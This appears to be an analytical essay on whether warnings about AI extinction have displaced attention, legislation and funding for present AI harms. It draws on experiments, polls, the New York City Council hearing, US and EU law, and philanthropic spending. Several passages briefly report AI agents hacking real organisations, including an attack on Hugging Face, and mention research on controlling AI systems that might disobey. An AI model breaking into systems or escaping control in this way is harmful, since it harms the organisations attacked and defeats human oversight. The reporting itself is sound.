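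A more basic problem is that participants can rate extinction and wrongful arrests nine out of ten each, while editors and legislators have to choose between them. In some of the studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank harms and to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Both tasks come closer to a real choice, but the published conclusion about distraction relies on the ratings.

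Another limitation is that the control group read nothing. The comparison therefore leaves out what readers miss when they get five articles on rogue AI instead of five on facial recognition.

No independent replication seems to have appeared, and the third study comes closest to one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a later survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It measured whether people changed their minds about extinction risk and its priority, not whether they came to care less about anything else. The audience had also chosen to attend, so it was not a random sample.

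### Worry and attention in climate research

Psychologists have studied competing worries in connection with climate change for longer than they have with AI. In 2006 Elke Weber popularised the idea that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that becoming more worried about one threat leaves them less worried about others. One of her examples was a group of Argentine farmers whose worry about the climate fell as their worry about politics rose.

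The Covid-19 pandemic offered a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later looked at worry and attention separately, and found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but worry about the two tended to rise together. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention but not a finite pool of worry.

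If the same is true of AI, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that extinction warnings don't reduce people's concern about present harms, and critics could also be right that the warnings lead people to talk less about those harms. The comparison is imperfect, because the pandemic and climate change have different causes and remedies, while extinction and biased decisions are both dangers of AI, often from the same companies. Worrying about one may therefore be more likely to make people worry about the other.

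### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that talking about it is bad strategy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that three years of prominent warnings had failed to produce a mass movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. The four came from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI risk. They want governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

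Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological reasons for the failure: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI.

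They wrote 18 messages and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them approve of every message.

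Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. The paper's summary ranks them last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results they were second-worst in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This forced choice is closer to the competition that critics describe than the Zurich ratings are. But it shows which messages people prefer, not how many would act on them, and a message can come last without putting anyone off. The test also did not measure whether reading about extinction made the messages about jobs less effective. If anything, the result counts against the diversion argument, since a message that fails to hold people's attention cannot draw much of it from other subjects.

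Trippenbach and colleagues also had survey data from June 2025 on about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI low among important problems, below war, climate change and unemployment, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots.

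They recommend that people who fear catastrophe campaign on nearer harms, in the hope of winning safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also restrain the most dangerous systems. They also warn that such a campaign could win age limits for chatbots and little else. Critics who work on present harms might welcome the new allies, or might object to people using those harms to advance a different cause.

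The advice also predates the resignations and hacks of 2026. Warnings may be more persuasive when they come from employees who quit their jobs, and after AI agents have broken into real companies.

### Polls before and after September 2026

Opinion polls reach more representative samples than the Zurich experiments and cover the weeks when the warnings were loudest, but they have no control group. They also vary so much in wording that the headline figures for fear of extinction are hard to compare:

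- On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". About 46% were very or somewhat concerned.
- Between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Public First asked 2,064 US adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to 63%.
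- At the end of that month, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The 46% and 73% figures don't show a rise, because more people will agree that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a more useful comparison over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The increase among liberals happened over three years, so the September warnings can't explain all of it.

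Many people were already worried about present harms before September. In a survey from earlier in 2026, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% feared that a technology would end the human race (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). The questions covered all technology, not just AI. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. This fear is also about the future, though a nearer one than extinction.

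The best evidence on what happened next comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. The figure might have fallen if extinction warnings had displaced everyday worries, or risen if all worries about AI had grown together. However, the question is too general to show whether people had become less worried about any one harm, such as surveillance.

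The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September about both kinds of danger. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm. After weeks of extinction warnings, then, most people still thought protecting workers was important. But respondents could call everything important, so this poll has the same weakness as the Zurich ratings.

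Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. This shows that people fear misuse more than autonomous AI, but critics of extinction warnings couldn't use it as evidence that people put present harms first, because the first answer would also include a terrorist who uses AI to build a biological weapon.

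Many people also took the warnings seriously without trusting the companies. About half of respondents in the Public First poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

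Ortutay and Sanders reported that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast and to want the government to limit its environmental harm. Liberals, most of whom are Democrats, are also the group whose fear of extinction has grown. This may mean that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others, but party loyalty could also explain the pattern, since Trump has dismissed the extinction warnings and attacked opponents of data centres.

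## Have extinction warnings displaced present harms in the press and in law-making?

Legislators have passed many laws against present harms since the extinction warnings began, and most of the setbacks to such laws came from people who want less regulation of every kind. The strongest evidence for displacement is the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where most of the discussion of risk was about possible catastrophes. Displacement in newspapers is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have counted the relevant stories.

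The press and legislatures are a tougher test of the diversion claim than surveys, because a front page or a council's calendar has room for only a few subjects. But there is no control group, so to infer what a parliament would have done without the warnings, researchers have to rely on earlier trends, drafts that predate them, or places where the warnings got less attention.

### Press coverage and online searches

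A good way to test whether extinction warnings have displaced present harms in the press would be to count the stories on each every month, from before the open letters of 2023 until after September 2026. Existing studies mostly sort the news in other ways. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyses millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, along with interviews with 57 AI professionals. It examines how people make sense of AI, such as whether they see it as a tool or a mind and whether they want to speed it up or slow it down. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears biased algorithms might both want to slow it down, so these categories can't show whether one worry replaced the other.

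Anthis and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis by Gilardi, one of the two researchers behind the Zurich experiments. This analysis comes closer to testing for displacement because it separates stories about existential risk from stories about immediate risks to society. It also has a category for "balanced risks", which a count of only those two kinds of story would miss.

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund studied 5,846 news articles from the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that media attention to AI rose tenfold and that the articles linked AI more closely with danger. With that much growth, present harms could get a much smaller share of AI stories and still get as many stories as before. Most of the growth came before the extinction statement of May 2023, so the statement cannot have caused that part.

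One early attempt to test the diversion claim, in late 2023, used evidence from new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. The writer worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics.

In the most detailed part of the study, the writer estimated how interest in extinction risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by about 0.1. Searches for Emily Bender rose by about 0.4, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software,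 by about 0.3. The other ten effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The writer named copyright as the only possible exception to the finding of no harm, but the fall in searches for AI ethics was also statistically significant. Neither fall is strong evidence, because the calculation assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search. The writer acknowledged that this assumption was false and called the results weak.

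The same analysis found that prominent critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the warnings as before them. These gains may not reflect more interest in present harms such as wrongful arrests, since many people probably followed Bender to read her attacks on the warnings.

The other evidence was that foundations were still making large grants to groups working on present harms, and that concern about climate change did not seem to have made people forget air pollution. The writer concluded only that extinction talk had not so far reduced attention to present harms or resources for addressing them. That was a fair reading of about six months of data, but those months were much quieter than the autumn of 2026.

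Researchers could test this better with the September warnings, because Coxon's resignation was sudden. They could compare coverage of deepfakes or facial recognition just before and just after 8 September, and then compare the difference with the change over the same weeks in earlier years. They would still have to separate the effect of his warning from that of the news about AI agents that had hacked real organisations, and decide whether to count stories about those hacks as coverage of extinction or of a present harm.

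### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British unions, organised the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signers included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation.

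The signers called the summit a missed opportunity. In their view it gave too much time to remote risks and too much influence to the companies that build frontier AI, and it left out the workers and communities that AI affects most. They mentioned people fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance.

The agenda supports their complaint about priorities. Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers replied that they did not mean to play down these subjects, but thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle them better. This reply has some merit, because a country can ban unfair dismissal by algorithm on its own but cannot stop a company from building a dangerous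 model abroad.

Without the warnings, however, there would probably have been no summit for the unions to attend. Sunak announced it in June 2023, about a week after the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement. His government had already decided in March not to propose new AI laws for the time being, so the summit did not replace a bill on algorithms at work. It may have taken time that ministers and officials could later have spent on such a bill, but that is much harder to show.

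Later summits provide a rough test, because if extinction warnings had displaced present harms, those harms should have received more attention once governments lost interest in extinction. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, they did, but mainly in words. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered jobs and the environment, and the French government helped to launch a foundation for AI in the public interest. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Vice President Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and much of the news from Paris was about investment.

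That same week, two decisions set back efforts to address present harms. The European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for damage caused by AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The British decision supports the critics' argument, because the institute kept its work on dangerous capabilities and gave up a subject they care about. But the new US administration was openly hostile to work on bias at the time, and that may explain the change better than fear of extinction does.

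India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It concentrated on access to AI, skills and economic development. More than 80 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration. The most concrete announcements were plans for data centres, which many critics focused on present harms oppose.

Safety received less attention at both summits, but most of the attention it lost went to growth. The comparison is rough, because the hosts had different interests and Donald Trump had returned to office between Bletchley and Paris. It still counts against the idea that extinction and present harms compete mainly with each other for attention.

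### New York City's ten-hour hearing

The New York City Council had both kinds of bill before it at once. On 5 October 2026, four weeks after Coxon's resignation, all 51 members met to question AI companies and consider ten bills. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that the Council had last held a hearing of this kind, called a Committee of the Whole, in 2022.

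Three former company researchers spoke first. Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, said OpenAI had taken days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

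They spoke about more than extinction. Turner described trying to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. AI in war is one of the present harms the Democratic Socialists had asked New Yorkers to testify about.

Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta then answered questions under oath. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy campaign group that also testified at the hearing, none of them could say how likely a catastrophe was or confirm that their company was insured against one. Musk's company SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena.

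In their call to a rally at City Hall, the Democratic Socialists blamed a "media firestorm" for the hearing, dismissed the new bills as vague, and said the council had already introduced legislation that would protect New Yorkers from real harms. In a guide for witnesses, their Tech Action Working Group wrongly stated that industry leaders had warned of extinction "in the distant future". Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, and Hubinger of the next ten years.

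Recent incidents, as well as extinction warnings, led to the hearing. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, linked it to a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. The headline of the New York City Council's announcement also mentioned "recent incident reports". The council might therefore have held a similar hearing if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, though probably with less publicity.

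The hearing displaced other council business. Hidalgo (2026) wrote in *This week in NYC’s #CivicTech* in mid-September that the council had "just cleared its calendar for AI". But city councils deal mostly with housing, policing, schools and rubbish, so the subjects that lost time may not have been harms from AI.

Time slots within the hearing were also unequal. The recording lasts a little over ten hours, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts* by the civic technology group BetaNYC, and EPIC's link to its own testimony starts almost nine hours in. Members of the public usually speak last at council hearings, whatever the subject, so the order is not a sign of special neglect. Still, fewer reporters and council members are probably listening in the ninth hour than in the first. BetaNYC has published each speaker's talking time, which a researcher could use to measure how much attention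 each subject received.

#### The ten bills

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, announced the package on 25 September. The main bill would ban businesses from selling or using an AI system in the city unless an outside body had validated it and a person could shut it down with a "kill switch". Other bills would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines, let New Yorkers sue when weak safeguards allow someone to misuse an AI system, and make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours. City agencies would also have to report how AI affects their staff.

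Several of these bills address present harms. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists all ten, including rules on chatbots and deepfakes. Two of them, bills 161 and 504, must be older than the September warnings, because the council numbers bills in order of introduction and bill 891 had a hearing in June. Bill 504 appears to be the one on deepfakes. If so, a hearing prompted partly by fears of extinction gave an existing bill against a present harm a much larger audience than it would otherwise have had.

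The main bill is also broader than critics of "frontier" regulation might expect. The Chamber complained that it would cover widely used, low-risk technology as well as the most powerful models. A facial recognition system would presumably need validation too, but validation would help someone like Angela Lipps only if the validators checked for false matches and examined how police use the matches.

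Tomkowitz's testimony also contains the best evidence for diversion in the New York case. He suggested that the council consider whether it needed the bills, because the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act. That law deals with catastrophic risks from the largest AI developers and would do little about a deepfake or a misleading chatbot. He also argued that ordinary customer service tools "do not pose the same risks as frontier or high-impact AI systems". Critics have long feared that laws on catastrophic risks would give businesses arguments like these against other rules. However, the Chamber opposes many kinds of regulation and would probably have found different arguments if the RAISE Act had not existed.

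#### The bills that were already waiting

One of the harms in the Democratic Socialists' guide was *surveillance pricing*, in which a business uses personal data to decide what each customer pays. In one investigation, the shop Target's app offered a television for $499 to people inside a store and $599 to people in the car park. On 12 November, five weeks after the hearing, the council voted to ban the practice in the city, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*).

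New York City voted 44 to 5 to bar surveillance pricing, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). Seattle had enacted a similar ban in October, so two large cities acted against this harm within ten weeks of Coxon's resignation. Menin sponsored the New York bill, and Mamdani supported it. Uber argued that the ban would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers, although it exempts genuine discounts and loyalty schemes.

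The September warnings evidently did not stop the bill, but they might have slowed it down. It had a hearing in June, as EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* mentions, and reached a vote about five months later. At the same speed, the ten bills from October would reach a vote in about March 2027, so the council was not obviously rushing bills about powerful AI past older ones. The Chamber was still asking for changes to the ten bills when it published its testimony in late October.

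A bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces is a more sensitive test of crowding out. Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that the bill already had the support of Mamdani's administration and a majority of the council in August. A bill with enough votes mainly needs time on the calendar, so a long delay after August would be stronger evidence for crowding out than the pricing ban's success is against it. Lobbying by shops and sports venues could also cause a delay, so it would have to be ruled out.

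The council's record before September gives some idea of what it would have done without the warnings. In November 2025 it passed a group of bills on the city's own use of AI (New York City Council, 2025). The bills created an office to audit agencies' systems and investigate complaints, and set standards for fairness and privacy. Menin, who sponsored the bill on standards, has therefore promoted laws on biased software, dangerous AI and unfair prices within a single year. This fits the idea that a politician's interest in one AI problem can extend to others.

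New York State followed a similar course. In June the legislature passed its own ban on surveillance pricing. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *New York still needs more AI regulation* that by mid-October it had also passed bills on chatbots and data centres, which were waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Lewis (2026) noted in *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* that by 9 November Hochul had signed a law limiting the chatbot features that companies may offer to children.

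### Laws in the United States

State legislatures have passed far more laws on present harms than on catastrophe. According to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), much of the states' attention has gone to consumer privacy, and some laws cover AI in health care, journalism and entertainment. Nearly all the state laws apply to a particular use or industry. The table lists the main examples from 2023 through 2025.

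| Harm | Laws passed |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes of candidates | By late 2025, 28 states had such laws, most of them passed since 2023 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Laws in most states, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes websites remove such images within 48 hours of a request |
| Discrimination by automated systems | Colorado and Illinois, both in 2024 |
| Harm from chatbots | New York and California on AI companions, and Illinois on AI therapy, all in 2025 |
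| Catastrophe from frontier models | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both in 2025 |

The number of laws is a crude measure, because one strong law can matter more than 20 weak ones. For example, a law against deepfakes of candidates costs AI companies little, while a law on automated hiring affects thousands of employers. But if state legislators had turned mainly to extinction risk, the last row should have more than two laws, and the other rows fewer.

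California is the best place to look for a conflict between extinction warnings and action on present harms, because its legislators argued about catastrophic risk for two years. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. That month he also signed 17 bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law on frontier models, and then a law to protect children who talk to companion chatbots.

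Present-harm bills that would have cost employers money did badly. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and a broader bill on automated decisions stalled in the legislature. Business groups had campaigned against both bills because of their cost, and Newsom objected that the first was too broad. The frontier law, SB 53, passed in the same session, which could be read as diversion, but nothing suggests that Newsom would have signed the vetoed bill without it.

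California and New York, the two states that passed laws on frontier AI, also passed laws on companion chatbots in the same year. If the two subjects simply competed for legislators' time, a state that passed one kind of law would be less likely to pass the other. The overlap doesn't prove that one kind of law helped the other, because both states have large Democratic majorities and regulate technology more than most. The spread of ChatGPT would also have led to many of these laws whatever anyone had said about extinction.

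Congress has paid attention to AI without doing much about it. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on the subject. One was about "doomsday scenarios", while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The forums produced a roadmap but no bill, as Gioino (2026) recounted in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. More of them dealt with present harms than with extinction, but they led to no law on either.

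President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both kinds of danger. It told agencies to address bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and it required companies to report safety tests of very powerful models. The early analysis counted the order as evidence against diversion, because it still addressed these present harms five months after the extinction statement. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

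The federal government has since also put pressure on state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Trump then set up a task force to sue states over such laws, and its first target was Colorado. Five weeks after the lawsuit, Colorado cut back its law against discrimination by automated systems, according to Gioino. This was probably the largest loss for US laws on present harms, and the people who caused it were trying to reduce regulation rather than prevent extinction.

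Critics of the warnings can reply that they help opponents of regulation indirectly. A government that believes AI could end the world may decide that it must build the technology before China does, and then treat a rule against biased hiring software as an obstacle. Trump does talk about beating China, but he dismisses the warnings, so they are probably not why he opposes regulation.

### The EU's AI Act before and after the warnings

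The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the warnings and 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the EU adopted the final version in 2024. The detailed draft is rare evidence in this dispute because it gives some idea of the law Europe might have had without the warnings.

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act was almost entirely about present harms. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for high-risk uses of AI in areas like hiring, credit, policing and border control. The final law kept this structure and added further bans, including bans on indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases and on using AI to read employees' emotions at work. It also requires public bodies and some companies to assess how high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights.

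Negotiators also added a chapter on general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful ones. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include a loss of control. So between 2021 and 2024 the law expanded to cover more present harms as well as the dangers that companies warn about. Campaigners against present harms still did not get everything they wanted. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the final law lets police use it in some cases, such as searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes. Extinction warnings cannot have caused these exceptions, because the 2021 draft already contained them, and the final law mostly added safeguards.

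A critic could fairly say that negotiators spent a great deal of time in 2023 on general-purpose models. In the last weeks of the talks, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, and the dispute took up hours that negotiators might have used to tighten the limits on surveillance. But ChatGPT might have caused that dispute even without the extinction warnings, because the 2021 draft had no clear place for a system with so many uses.

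The EU passed two other laws on present harms in 2024. One limits how companies such as Uber may use algorithms to manage their workers, and the other requires member states to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which address present harms, by more than a year. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply. The Commission said that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that European companies needed simpler rules. Industry had asked for a delay on the same grounds. The timing alone resembles the diversion that critics describe, but the Commission's stated reasons were different.

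## Where do research money and access to government go?

One funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit about ten times as much to AI safety in 2026 as the main coalition of public-interest foundations plans to spend on AI in an average year. Critics of the extinction warnings are right that the gap is large. But there is little evidence that AI safety took this money from work on present harms, because most of it comes from donors who had other priorities. Access to government is more evenly split between the two sides, though technology executives now have more of it in Washington than either.

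### How large is the gap?

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up and supply much of its money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from early September 2026, gives its funding totals for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting people and starting organisations. It counts biosecurity separately, and the totals may leave out some AI policy grants.

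The closest counterpart among funders concerned with present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: the arts, work, democracy, education and security. The coalition announced its first grants from a shared fund in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

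| Funder | Amount | Period | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion (forecast) | 2026 | The same, with $352 million committed in August alone |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years from October 2025 | Pledges by ten foundations across five areas |
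| Humanity AI's shared fund | Over $18 million | Announced May 2026 | $8 million awarded and $10 million set aside for an open call |

Some larger figures mostly cover causes other than AI. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that total includes global health and animal welfare. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 giving to all causes at just over $1 billion, so AI safety received about a third.

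The ratio of ten to one also overstates the difference in what the two sides can spend this year, because a commitment may cover several years. Coefficient promised $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total. Humanity AI's money also arrives slowly, although its member foundations make their own grants outside the shared fund.

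Neither total corresponds exactly to one side of the dispute. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI, and the same amount for Student Defense to write guidance for colleges. Both projects are worthwhile, but neither directly addresses harms such as wrongful arrests. Coefficient gave Epoch AI $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres, which campaigners against the centres could use.

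Even so, grants to individual organisations differ greatly in size. TechEquity, which campaigns to hold technology companies accountable for their effect on the economy, received one of the $500,000 grants. Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. It studies how to control AI systems that might disobey, and it helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

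### Did one field take the other's money?

Tuna and Moskovitz's other main causes are global health and farm animal welfare, so if they had not given money to AI safety, it would more likely have gone to malaria nets than to research on facial recognition. Even those causes have not obviously lost money to AI safety. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion, and it says its giving to farm animal welfare is also growing.

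The nearest thing to a counterexample is Open Philanthropy's programme on criminal justice reform in the United States, a subject related to several present harms. Open Philanthropy spun the programme off with $50 million in 2021, but that was more than a year before the open letters, and the programme was not about AI.

Foundations that already paid for work on present harms gave more after the warnings began. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it granted another $1.1 million over two years. Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League grew from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, without saying how soon they would spend it. Six of the ten later joined Humanity AI, so its $500 million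 may include some of the same money.

These figures do not rule out diversion. Foundations might have given even more to work on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a handful of well-known grantees may have done better than the rest. But the best-documented recent loss of grants began in April 2025, when the US National Science Foundation started cancelling research grants on misinformation and on diversity because they did not fit the Trump administration's priorities.

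Competition for staff is a more plausible way for AI safety to draw resources away from work on present harms. Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to attract talent, which an organisation relying on $500,000 grants cannot match. Someone with a rare mix of technical and legal skills could work full time for either side, but not both. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a member of Coefficient's staff, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that too few people can find and vet projects. With that much money available, staff are scarcer than funding. Researchers could test this by tracking how many people left work on present harms for AI safety, but nobody seems to have done so.

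### The money still to come

The largest sums have not reached any cause yet. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the 80% of their equity that its seven founders had promised to give away was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at Anthropic's debut valuation of $1.5 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

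None of these pledges reserves the money for extinction risk. Olson reported that Anthropic named AI's effect on the labour market as one possible use of its fund and said it would keep safety research in-house. Animal charities and charities that give cash to poor households are preparing to ask for some of the employees' money, though the employees cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. The OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), went to 208 community groups for work such as job training and mental health support for veterans. These grants equalled about 0.03% of the value of the foundation's stake.

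### Two research communities

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They associate safety with control, deception and existential risk, and ethics with bias and other present harms. Using keywords and then a language model, they identified 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

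They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If specialists in two groups of this size chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half.

The split is therefore real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. In the study, 51% of the researchers in the network had records that matched keywords from both fields. The published percentages are exactly consistent with one another if every collaboration involving these researchers is excluded, so the 83.1% seems to cover only collaborations between researchers whose records matched one field.

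Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the safety and ethics fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the network's overall structure.

The nearly equal number of papers is weak evidence that neither field is badly short of money, because the count depends on which conferences the study includes. Its list has two substantial ethics conferences and one small security conference, and it leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears. Co-authorship also does not show who funded the work.

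A lot of work described as "safety" research has nothing to do with extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) classified 383 papers, found by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and following citations from 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in a classifier's data that cause it to make mistakes. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

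Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included "robust" in their search terms, which favours papers on ordinary reliability, and left out forums and most preprints. Their paper therefore shows how broadly engineers use the word "safety", but not what Coefficient's grantees do with their grants. Some of the grantees' work could still help with present harms. For example, methods for seeing why a model made a decision might expose a biased welfare algorithm as well as a deceptive agent.

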